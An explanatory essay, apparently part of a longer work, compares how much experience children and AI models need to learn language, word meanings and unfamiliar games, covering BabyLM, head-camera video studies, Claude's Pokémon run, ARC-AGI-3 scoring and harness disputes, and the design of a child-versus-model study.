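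Chinchilla, the model that beat the Italian students on nested sentences, learned from about a trillion tokens, by Frank's figure. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so this is roughly 750 billion words. Dividing by 100 million gives a ratio of 7,500 to 1. The ratio changes a great deal with the person chosen:

| Person | Words heard or read | Chinchilla's tokens for each of those words |
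|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 170,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 17,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million | 2,500 |

Frank describes the gap as a factor of up to 100,000 for children and at least 1,000 for the most literate adults. Training sets have grown since Chinchilla was released in 2022. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) puts the usual amount at trillions of words. A model trained on ten trillion words would have received 100,000 times as many as our twelve-year-old.

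These ratios compare amounts of experience, not sample efficiency, because the model and the child ended up with different skills. Chinchilla was trained on text about tax law and organic chemistry, which five-year-olds don't need in order to talk. To compare efficiency, we would have to find when in its training Chinchilla first matched five-year-olds on a particular test. If it reached their vocabulary score after 1% of its training, the vocabulary ratio for a child who hears a lot of speech would be 170 to 1 instead of 17,000 to 1.

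Frank also argues that researchers usually give models complex reasoning tasks and children simple ones with plenty of support, so part of the apparent gap may come from the tests. But he expects a gap to remain, since adults pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language than the models did.

### What a word count leaves out

A child who hears "cup" may be holding one or drinking from it. Frank names this sensory experience as one possible reason why children need fewer words than language models do, and conversation as another. Adults simplify what they say to small children and talk about things that both can see. A child can also ask what something is called, while a model in training usually gets whatever text comes next.

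Counting only words therefore makes children look more efficient than they are. Nobody knows by how much, because there is no agreed way to convert visual experience into an equivalent number of words. Even for vision alone, the gap between a child and a model depends on how we count images. A child awake for 4,000 hours a year has seen about 72 million seconds of the world by her fifth birthday. DINOv3, a widely used vision model, was trained on about 1.7 billion images. If each second counts as one image, that is 24 times as many as she has seen. At ten images a second, the lower of the two rates that Buckner used for babies with toys, it is only 2.4 times as many. But ten successive views of the same scene teach her less than ten unrelated photographs would.

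Sight can't explain the whole language gap, since children born blind also learn to talk. They still have touch, movement and conversation, so this doesn't rule out sensory experience in general.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by holding the amount of language constant. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited them to train language models on about as many words as a child might encounter. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". They may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection.

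A word limit doesn't stop entrants from showing a model the same words hundreds of times. The organisers found in 2024 that entries which used more computation tended to do better, and they judged so much repetition implausible for a child. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the current limits, counting repeats, at a billion words for a Strict model and 100 million for a Strict-Small model, which usually means ten passes through the text. Entrants also submit copies of the model saved at fixed points during training, so the organisers can see how fast it learned.

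Most of the scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to two texts, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. On other tasks, the model gets some extra training before the test. In 2025 the organisers ranked entries separately for language tasks and for resemblance to people. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), AMLM hard decay won on language tasks in Strict-Small. It learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides during training.

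The 2025 round also let entrants add pictures, or train a model through exchanges with a larger "teacher" model. If sight and conversation explain children's efficiency, we might expect these entries to win. Gul and colleagues report that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baseline models, and no entry with a teacher beat the entries in the Strict track. This is only weak evidence against the two explanations, because there were few such entries and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for seeing and handling real objects.

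For 2026 the organisers merged both options into the main tracks and added a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese. They say it is still hard to get models of this size to learn from examples in a prompt. Frank made the same observation in 2023, and thought that even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game.

The current 100-million-word collection is about the size of a child's language exposure, but only 28.4 million of its words are speech to children. The rest includes film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. More speech to children might not help much, though. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which supplies the data for the multilingual track, cites a study in which training on such speech did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German.

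A good score in the challenge shows that some learner can pick up a piece of grammar from 100 million words, which is useful evidence against the claim that this is impossible. It doesn't show that children learn it the same way. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) goes further, arguing that with so little text, a model's behaviour depends mainly on its built-in biases, such as its architecture and starting values, and that researchers rarely have independent reasons to think children share those biases.

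### Learning from a child's camera

Other researchers train models on what children see and hear, recorded by head-mounted cameras. One collection, SAYCam, holds about 500 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months.

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one of these children, less than a week of waking life. The model received video frames paired with what someone said at that moment, and learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In the test, it had to pick which of four frames showed a named object, such as a ball. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a far larger model trained on internet pictures, scored only 66.7% on the same test, so some of the frames were probably ambiguous.

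Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on all three children's recordings. The models scored 51%, 49% and 43% on a new test with 41 categories instead of 22. Vong and Lake suspect that the third did worst because that child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. For the first child, using about three and a half times as much data as the 2024 study raised the score on the older test only slightly, to 63.2%.

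Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in the newer BabyView collection. Their best model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects, but it processed images with DINOv3, which had been trained on 1.7 billion images. When the image-processing part had learned only from the children's video, the score was far lower, though still above chance. The 81.6% therefore shows that the recordings contain enough information for a learner that can already see well to match words to objects.

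Frank and colleagues also found that most speech was of little use for learning names. An AI model judged that only 10% of the frames came with words about something visible (a check against human ratings suggests about 16%). A model trained on only those frames and their words scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on everything. A parent who points at a dog while naming it may be helping the child select useful examples in the same way.

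In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on part of SAYCam, including 138 hours of video clips paired with speech. They tested it on ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard tests for small children. In the memory task, for example, the test-taker sees pairs of animals and picks the new one. The researchers plan to test children on the adapted tasks later. The model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, released in 2024, on the mathematics tasks, which include counting and judging which of two pictures shows more objects. However, it had first practised on 113,000 examples of such tasks, which GPT-4o presumably had not. The model did very poorly on video recorded by adults. According to the paper's supplement, the objects in question fill 57% of a frame in the babies' video and 4% in the adults'.

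*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model can learn about objects and movement without language. The model is given one full video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it must work out what is moving and what moves together. The researchers can then use its predictions to answer questions about a scene without further training. For example, to find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup in the picture and see which other parts the model moves with it.

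After training on 868 hours of BabyView, this model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and it scored close to 100% on most short tests of physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another. These physical tests were lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the actual outcome than the unchanged first frame was. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the recordings only once and in order of the child's age. That makes it a closer match to a child than most of these models. Aw and colleagues had no children's scores on these tasks, so they compared the model with specialised vision systems, and it matched many of them.

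None of these figures for hours of video covers everything that went into the models. The best word learner also relied on the pictures used to train DINOv3. For BabyVLM-V2, Wang and colleagues used CLIP and a related model to discard frames that didn't fit the words, so models trained on internet data helped select its training data. The vision part of BabyVLM-V2 also went through its pictures 100 times. People designed the procedures that turn the world model's predictions into answers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into children's brains, which raises the question of how to count evolution in the comparison.

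### Is pretraining like childhood or like evolution?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Anyone who compares the model's learning with a child's has to decide what pretraining corresponds to.

One answer is to compare pretraining with childhood, because most of what a model learns in pretraining is knowledge that people also acquire after birth. Genes can't contain the English word for "shoe", for example. Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel that passes on only information that affects survival and stays true for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or at most 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much. On this view, children need thousands of times fewer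 words than models because they learn more efficiently.

The second answer is that evolution gives children a head start over a network, which begins pretraining with random internal numbers. Frank lists evolutionary history among the possible reasons why children need so little language, since they may be born with some grasp of objects and agents or with brains organised to acquire that grasp quickly. If we count from the start of pretraining, the model's total includes learning what evolution already gave the child. After pretraining, the model can often learn an invented word or an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples in the prompt. Supporters of this answer would compare that later step with a child's learning, which would make the model look far more efficient.

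The third answer is that pretraining corresponds to neither evolution nor childhood. Evolution shaped brains without passing on anything individual ancestors had learned, whereas pretraining text consists of things people learned and wrote down. Those people had evolved brains and childhood experience, and they could draw on thousands of years of culture. A model trained on a physics textbook gets conclusions that took people centuries to reach, and neither a genome nor a toddler's daily experience contains anything like that.

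The third answer is the most accurate, but the other two are each partly right. A model's knowledge of the word "shoe" resembles what people learn in childhood, and its readiness to learn from a few examples partly resembles what people inherit through evolution. Pretraining produces both at once, so we can't subtract one and compare the rest.

The choice also affects Chollet's formula. If pretraining counts as priors, it can add at most 1 to the denominator, however long it took. If it counts as experience, it can add much more, because information that a slow learner misses is counted again. The child's evolutionary past is treated more favourably, as priors, so the formula counts only the information in her genes and not the hundreds of millions of years it took to evolve. But counting pretraining as priors can also put the model at a disadvantage, because it can lower the generalization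 difficulty and therefore the credit for solving the task.

Researchers can avoid some of the problem of unequal experience by making two separate comparisons. They can give an untrained network a child's experience, as in BabyLM, and compare it with a child learning from birth. They can also compare a finished model with an older child or an adult on something new to both, which is the idea behind ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The model may do better in one comparison and the human in the other.

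### What to put along the bottom of a learning curve

A learning curve shows a learner's score rising with experience, and the unit of experience can decide who looks faster. Suppose a child and a model both learn the names of 50 invented objects until they get 80% right. The child plays with the objects and an adult, who uses about 60 words each time one comes up. The model gets photographs with three-word captions. These invented figures show what each needs:

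| Unit | Child | Model | Needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 300 | 4,000 | Child |
| Words | 18,000 | 12,000 | Model |
| Time | 10 hours | 30 minutes | Model |
| Energy | 200 watt-hours | 350 watt-hours | Child |

The energy figures assume 20 watts for the child's brain and 700 for the model's chip. Computation is harder to compare, because estimates of the brain's computation per second vary enormously. Gul and colleagues set no limit on computation in BabyLM, partly because they doubt that the entries use more than a child's brain does.

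The right unit depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to teach a robot from a few demonstrations should count examples, and someone who pays for the chips should count computation. For a claim about how children learn language, the words and scenes they encounter matter most. Chollet adds risk, which matters when failed attempts are dangerous, as they are for a child learning to cross the road.

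Learning curves can also cross even when the unit is the same. Frank and colleagues converted their word-learning results into years by assuming 4,000 waking hours a year, which makes their full set of recordings equal to about seven months. By that point, their best model was already choosing the right picture for most words, while children with a full year of experience know few of them, according to their parents. In the second year, the children's curve rises far more steeply than the model's. The model therefore appears to learn faster if the required level of skill is low, but the child may learn faster if it is higher.

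The model leads early partly because it started with DINOv3's vision and received the speech as written words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. The two curves also come from different kinds of data. Each point on the model's curve is a new model trained from scratch on a given amount of video, shown repeatedly and in random order. The copies that BabyLM entrants save during training show how one learner changes, which is closer to how a child develops. To get comparable data from children, researchers would have to test the same children every few months, since an average over children of different ages can rise smoothly even if each child improves in sudden jumps.

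## How can models and people be compared on unfamiliar games?

A new video game lets researchers observe some learning in an afternoon, whereas testing the same children every few months takes years. If nobody explains the rules, a person and a model both have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The computer can log every action, so researchers can plot both learning curves against the number of actions taken.

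Testing people and models on a new game ensures only that neither has practised that game. People still have years of experience with walls, doors and other games, and a model has whatever its training data contained about them.

### Atari and Animal-AI

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned from the screen by trial and error, played many of 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester. Lake and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the tester had practiced each game for about two hours and the network for about 924. People pick up a new video game within minutes, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), which cites Lake's paper and a 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues of how people learn Atari games. Later programs needed much less practice than DQN. In 2021 EfficientZero's median score was slightly above the human reference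 after two hours of play per game.

Those programs learned by adjusting their internal numbers as they played. A language model's numbers normally stay fixed during a game, so it can learn only from the record of the game in its prompt. How much it can learn therefore depends heavily on how much of that record the harness keeps.

Few of these comparisons involve children. In one exception, from 2022, Voudouris and colleagues used Animal-AI, a simulated arena where the player looks for food in tasks adapted from experiments on animals. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs, including the two best from a 2019 competition. The children and the programs did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, find food by elimination, or keep track of food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools. Because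 everyone faced the same tasks in the same arena, the researchers could compare the groups on each kind of task and find differences that a single total would have hidden.

In 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the same arena. The models completed some tasks without special training, but the children did better. Those models are now well out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

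### Seventy-eight hours in Mt. Moon

The best-known comparison of a model with a child playing a game, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red, involved no children. In this 1996 game, the player explores a cartoon world, trains creatures to fight and collects eight badges. An Anthropic employee began streaming Claude's attempts in early 2025. On the second attempt, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. It walked in circles, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill, and the attempt ended after 35,000 actions with two of the eight badges collected.

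The forum essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* gives these details and concludes that Claude did worse than a six-year-old would. It reports that the average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours, a third of the time Claude spent in one cave.

A reader objected that the author was too confident about what children can do. At eight or nine, this reader couldn't leave the first room, which requires standing on a carpet and pressing "down". An earlier Claude model got stuck in the same place. So many players missed this exit that the makers of the remake, Pokémon FireRed, made the carpet stick out. Other players remembered mistaking a forest exit for a wall, or deleting a saved game because they thought they had lost.

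Readers also disagreed about whom to compare Claude with. One suggested people picked at random from around the world, because games rely on conventions that regular players know. Another proposed someone who had read everything written about the game, and was told that this person should also have no hands or eyes. Others defended the verdict, saying that Pokémon is made for children and that a stuck child tries something else sooner than Claude did. The reader who had raised the objection later conceded that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been hard to dispute.

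Nobody had measured either age group. One reader wished someone would stream a single six-year-old playing without help. Even the 26-hour figure is doubtful, because it comes from a website where players enter their own times. Children who gave up in Mt. Moon are missing from the average because they never finished.

The gap also depends on whether we count hours or actions. By the essay's estimate, Claude took about 250 actions an hour because it wrote out its reasoning before each one. Its 78 hours in the cave therefore came to roughly 19,500 actions. A child who presses a button once a second would make that many presses in under five and a half hours, which is a long time to be stuck in a cave but not an unbelievable one. (One of Claude's actions may have contained several presses, which would widen the gap again.)

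### Memory, milestones and later models

Claude's harness included a store of notes, a second copy of Claude that criticised them, and tools for controlling the game. Before the third attempt, the developers added a new system of short-term and long-term notes. Navigation improved, so poor memory had been part of the problem. But better storage couldn't stop Claude from misjudging its progress. After it lost a battle and found itself back outside Mt. Moon, it wrongly concluded that it had already got through and deleted its notes on the route.

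The reader who had been stuck in the first room suggested judging memory, vision and planning separately, and guessed that Claude's planning might be as good as a person's while its visual memory was worse than a six-year-old's. A tester could check this by giving the model an accurate map that it can't delete. If the model still went in circles, poor memory would be unlikely to be the cause.

Badge counts measure progress in an unfinished game, and badges are better milestones than most because the game's designers chose them long before anyone tested a model. The counts show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further than its predecessors, but they don't account for time, so a player who took 78 hours to get through a cave still gets full credit.

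Other models have since finished games in the series. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, using a harness that supplied information about the map as text. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten FireRed with a harness that gave it only the picture. The 2025 verdict is therefore out of date on whether models can finish such a game. What it says about children remains untested, and OpenAI gives no playing time to compare with theirs.

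Pokémon is also far from new to a model, because the training data probably includes many guides to it. A game released after training ended is a better test of learning. OpenAI gives one example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. But that game is a sequel, so parts of it may have been familiar, and a single win without human scores for comparison doesn't show whether the model learned faster than a person would.

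### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, uses games written for it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 public and the rest hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys and sometimes use a pointer, and gets no instructions. Nothing happens between the player's turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as door keys.

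The benchmark follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning, and measures efficiency by counting actions. ARC Prize's current rules work like this:

1. About ten members of the public try each game. Only first attempts count, because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains, a second would measure memory of the game.
2. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took. The middle person's count is the human baseline, h. If the number of people is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two in the middle.
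3. If the model completes the level in a actions, its level score is (h/a)², up to a limit of 115%.
4. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on.
5. A model that doesn't finish can't score more than the weighted share of the levels it completed.
6. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose four people complete the fourth level of a game, in 28, 33, 40 and 71 actions. The third person sets the baseline at 40. A model that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)² = 64%. A model that takes 80, twice the baseline, scores 25%. If the game has five levels, the whole calculation might look like this:

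| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (limit) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The products add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 43%. It completed four of the five levels and used 38% more actions on them than the baselines add up to. Had it played those four levels at the human pace, it would have scored 67%, the most it can get without finishing. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after applying the limit, which would allow 132%. Its text and ARC Prize's documentation both say 115%.)

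*ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons for these choices. Squaring penalises a model that tries everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight because players must combine what they learned on earlier ones, whereas they can sometimes pass the first level by luck. The limit stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play on others.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a model would score at most 4% on that level. But levels must be played in order, so a model stopped on level 2 cannot try levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight in a five-level game. People instead had a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes per game.

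### Why the average person doesn't score 100%

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure describes a panel as a whole. ARC Prize included a game if at least two people finished it. Its results for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

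People who fail to complete a level don't affect its baseline. In the game that two people finished, the baseline for the last level is the slower finisher's action count, and the other twelve players are left out. A model is therefore compared with nearly all the players on early levels, but only with the strongest on late levels, which count most toward the score. OpenAI used the published game logs to estimate what the average tester would score under ARC Prize's rules, and got 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but others can check its estimate against the same logs.

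The forum user momom2 likened the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for models to p-hacking, or choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The user objected that the rules guarantee people a high score, penalize anything below the human level, and hide anything above it.

ARC Prize had already changed two rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline at launch as the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize replaced that baseline because a single lucky choice could determine it. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, because someone who beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

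Neither change deals with the people who drop out of the baseline. Momom2's criticism of the headline is fair, because the human "100%" reflects whether anyone finished, while the AI "under 1%" reflects how efficiently one model played. The criticism is weaker when applied to the score itself, which reasonably measures how far a model is from a competent first-time player.

The average of 48% may also understate what people can do. As in the ARC-AGI-2 trials, participants earned a bonus for each success, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the time allowed. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of people who rushed through the games with little effort, but someone who tried for six minutes and then moved on still counts as having failed.

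### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether that score means complete failure. If all the games had five levels, a model that completed only the first level of each game, using four times the human number of actions, would score 0.42% even though it had completed a fifth of all the levels.

The harness also lowered scores. In July 2026 OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games and found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, only about 40 pictures fit.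 OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize had used a plain harness because a specially built one can contain its designers' understanding of the games. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, which the harness's designers had not seen, it scored 0.0% either way. In his answer to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark aren't allowed, but general settings that every customer can use are. He accepted that companies would use different settings, as long as they reported them and the cost.

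ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* followed this approach in September and gave results for both kinds of harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long records. These are some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
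|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affects performance with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its reasoning into the visible notes, which this harness keeps.

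Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### Which score is comparable with people?

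ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person tested under the Standard harness's conditions would forget their plans after each move and have to rely on a notebook.

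The match still isn't exact. The testers had no scratch pad, while a model keeps a written record of the game and can consult it. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, only actions that reach the game count, however long the model reasons between them. The human testers were short of time but faced no penalty for extra clicks, so many of them probably clicked to see what would happen when they could have worked it out. A fairer human baseline would come from people who had plenty of time and knew that every action counted. They would probably need fewer actions than the current testers did.

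With this reservation, Astra's action counts are impressive. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures also address part of momom2's complaint, because they show play above the human level, which the score's limit hides. However, Astra was more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $12.78 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

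Astra's 62.7% is also above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, but that estimate is for the public games, and Astra played the hidden ones. ARC Prize is inconsistent about which set is harder. In its paper, it says the hidden games are harder for both people and models, but in its testing policy, it says the public games are harder than the hidden set Astra played.

The games may also not have been entirely new to the models in September. Even if nobody had leaked the games' details, the format had been public since March, and a company could have trained its models on thousands of generated games of the same kind. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, either by accident or on purpose. A person who had spent a month on such games would no longer count as a first-time player, even with a game she had never seen.

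### Do people and models explore in the same way?

Equal action counts don't show that a person and a model solved a game in the same way. Someone who pushes a block five times may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore asked 64 people to think aloud while they played the public games. They compared 144 successful human attempts with published records of model runs, most of which used specially built harnesses.

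People and models both used analogies with games they knew, in 25.7% of the human attempts and 21.8% of the successful model runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire. Both usually corrected their false beliefs about the rules, people in 11 of 15 cases and models in 451 of 593.

People and models differed most clearly in how they described the rules. Half of the human attempts included rough descriptions, such as that an enemy follows the player's path, without saying how far behind, compared with 14.3% of the successful model runs. One model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers with a round trip of eight moves. People also explored more often without a particular idea to test.

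Some of this difference may come from how people and models had to report their reasoning. People talked while they played, and speech is usually vaguer than writing. One of the harnesses makes the model write the rules as a working program, which can't be vague. Researchers could ask models for a running commentary like the one people gave and check whether their rules are still exact.

### Many new games at once

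A single set of games can favor people or models by chance, so some researchers have built much larger collections. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, which people then helped correct. Each of 106 adults played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played the same games, also for two minutes of game time, with the game pausing every second while the model chose its next actions.

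The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, averaged across games with a geometric mean, which low scores pull down sharply. A model that equalled the median person on half the games and got the minimum score of 1% on the rest would average 10%. The models tested made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and mostly scored 10–30% of the human median on the others. They did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

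According to *VISTA* (2026), AI GameStore's human reference is the median of everyone who played a game, while ARC-AGI-3's is based only on people who completed the level. Including weak players lowers AI GameStore's reference, so a score of 100% is easier to reach there than on ARC-AGI-3.

Newer models have done better on other collections. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that the strongest commercial models get about 60% of the way through the games in its PlayerBench collection. Its human baseline comes from 15 first-time players, who had the same instructions as the models but played in real time.

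*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) removed pictures and time pressure. Its 70 games appear as short strings of text and have hidden rules, such as that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Players can experiment in a separate mode where mistakes carry no penalty. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the games, while at least one person beat each of the 70 at the first attempt. The human figure is again the combined result of a panel, and many of its members came from puzzle-solving communities. Together, the models beat 57 games.

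Battleday and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules to check that the difficulty lay in finding them. With the rules, it beat 69 games instead of 18. On the levels that both Gemini and people had beaten without this help, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49. This suggests similar efficiency, but only on the levels Gemini could beat unaided, which were probably the easier ones.

Battleday and colleagues also translated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in March, completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people did. They take this as evidence that much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is visual. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also points to perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not the limit, because Claude Opus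 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly from the same grids once it had the Duke harness.

However, Battleday and colleagues' harness also kept Gemini's reasoning from one turn to the next, which ARC Prize's harness didn't do in March. Whoever translated the games into text did part of the player's work by deciding which coloured cells formed an object. Running Gemini on the original grids in Battleday and colleagues' harness would show how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from the text.

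## How would one design a comparison from start to finish?

It is easier to match memory, instructions and scoring before a test than to argue about them afterwards, as people did over the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. A hypothetical study with invented results can show the design decisions in order. It tests whether a vision-language model, Model V, learns a new sorting rule from a few examples as well as six-year-olds do.

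In each item, the test-taker sees pictures of invented creatures sorted into a left-hand box and a right-hand box. Each item has its own sorting rule, for example that creatures with curly tails go on the left. The test-taker then decides which box a new creature belongs in.

### Write down the claim and what would refute it

The researchers have to define "as well as" with a number, because no study can show that two averages are exactly equal. A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. The researchers decide that the model can score up to 10 points below the children and still count as doing as well. They set this limit before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen a gap of 12 points can easily decide that 15 would have been acceptable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets its limits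 for equivalence in advance.

The claim is that Model V's average score is no more than 10 points below that of six-year-olds at six schools in Leeds. The gap is the model's average minus the children's, and its 95% confidence interval decides the result:

- If the whole interval is above −10, the data support the claim.
- If the whole interval is below −10, they refute it.
- If the interval includes −10, the question stays open.

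The researchers publish this plan before the main test. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, considers this especially important with language models because it is so easy to try another prompt or setting. Lin's companion protocol, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), recommends naming a measure after the behaviour observed. In the plan, the researchers therefore call their measure "accuracy at sorting by a new rule" rather than "intelligence" or "reasoning".

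### Choose the children and write the items

The study needs 144 six-year-olds (calculated below), 24 from each of six schools. The researchers invite every six-year-old at these schools, so that teachers don't pick the children they expect to do well. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers many of the other choices.

The researchers write 240 new items and keep them off the internet. Unless they can run the model on their own computers, they also need its provider to agree not to store the items or train on them.

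A few examples can fit several rules. If every creature on the left is large and has a curly tail, a child who sorts by size isn't making a mistake. The first two examples in each item therefore differ only in the feature that matters. Later examples also vary in size and colour, to show that neither matters. Twenty adults try all the items, and the researchers rewrite any item that several adults get wrong.

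The 240 items need creatures and rules that really differ. If a program generated them from ten templates, a test-taker who failed one item would probably fail its near copies too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large.

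### Pilot with both, then fix the instructions

In a pilot, twelve other children and Model V try 30 practice items that won't appear in the main test. The researchers watch for children who point at an example instead of a box, and for model answers that don't name a box. They may revise the children's instructions and the model's prompt up to three times each. They also check whether the items are too easy, because they can't learn much from the comparison if everybody scores 95%.

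Then they fix both versions, because changing the prompt can greatly change a model's score, as it did for Tan and colleagues. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which just renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In the sorting study, half of the trials swap the contents of the two boxes, for children and model alike, so a preference for one side can't help.

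### Set attempts, time and tools

Each test-taker gives one answer per new creature and isn't told whether it was right. The examples stay in view, so neither the child nor the model has to remember them. No test-taker gets a code tool, because the study tests whether they can find the rule themselves.

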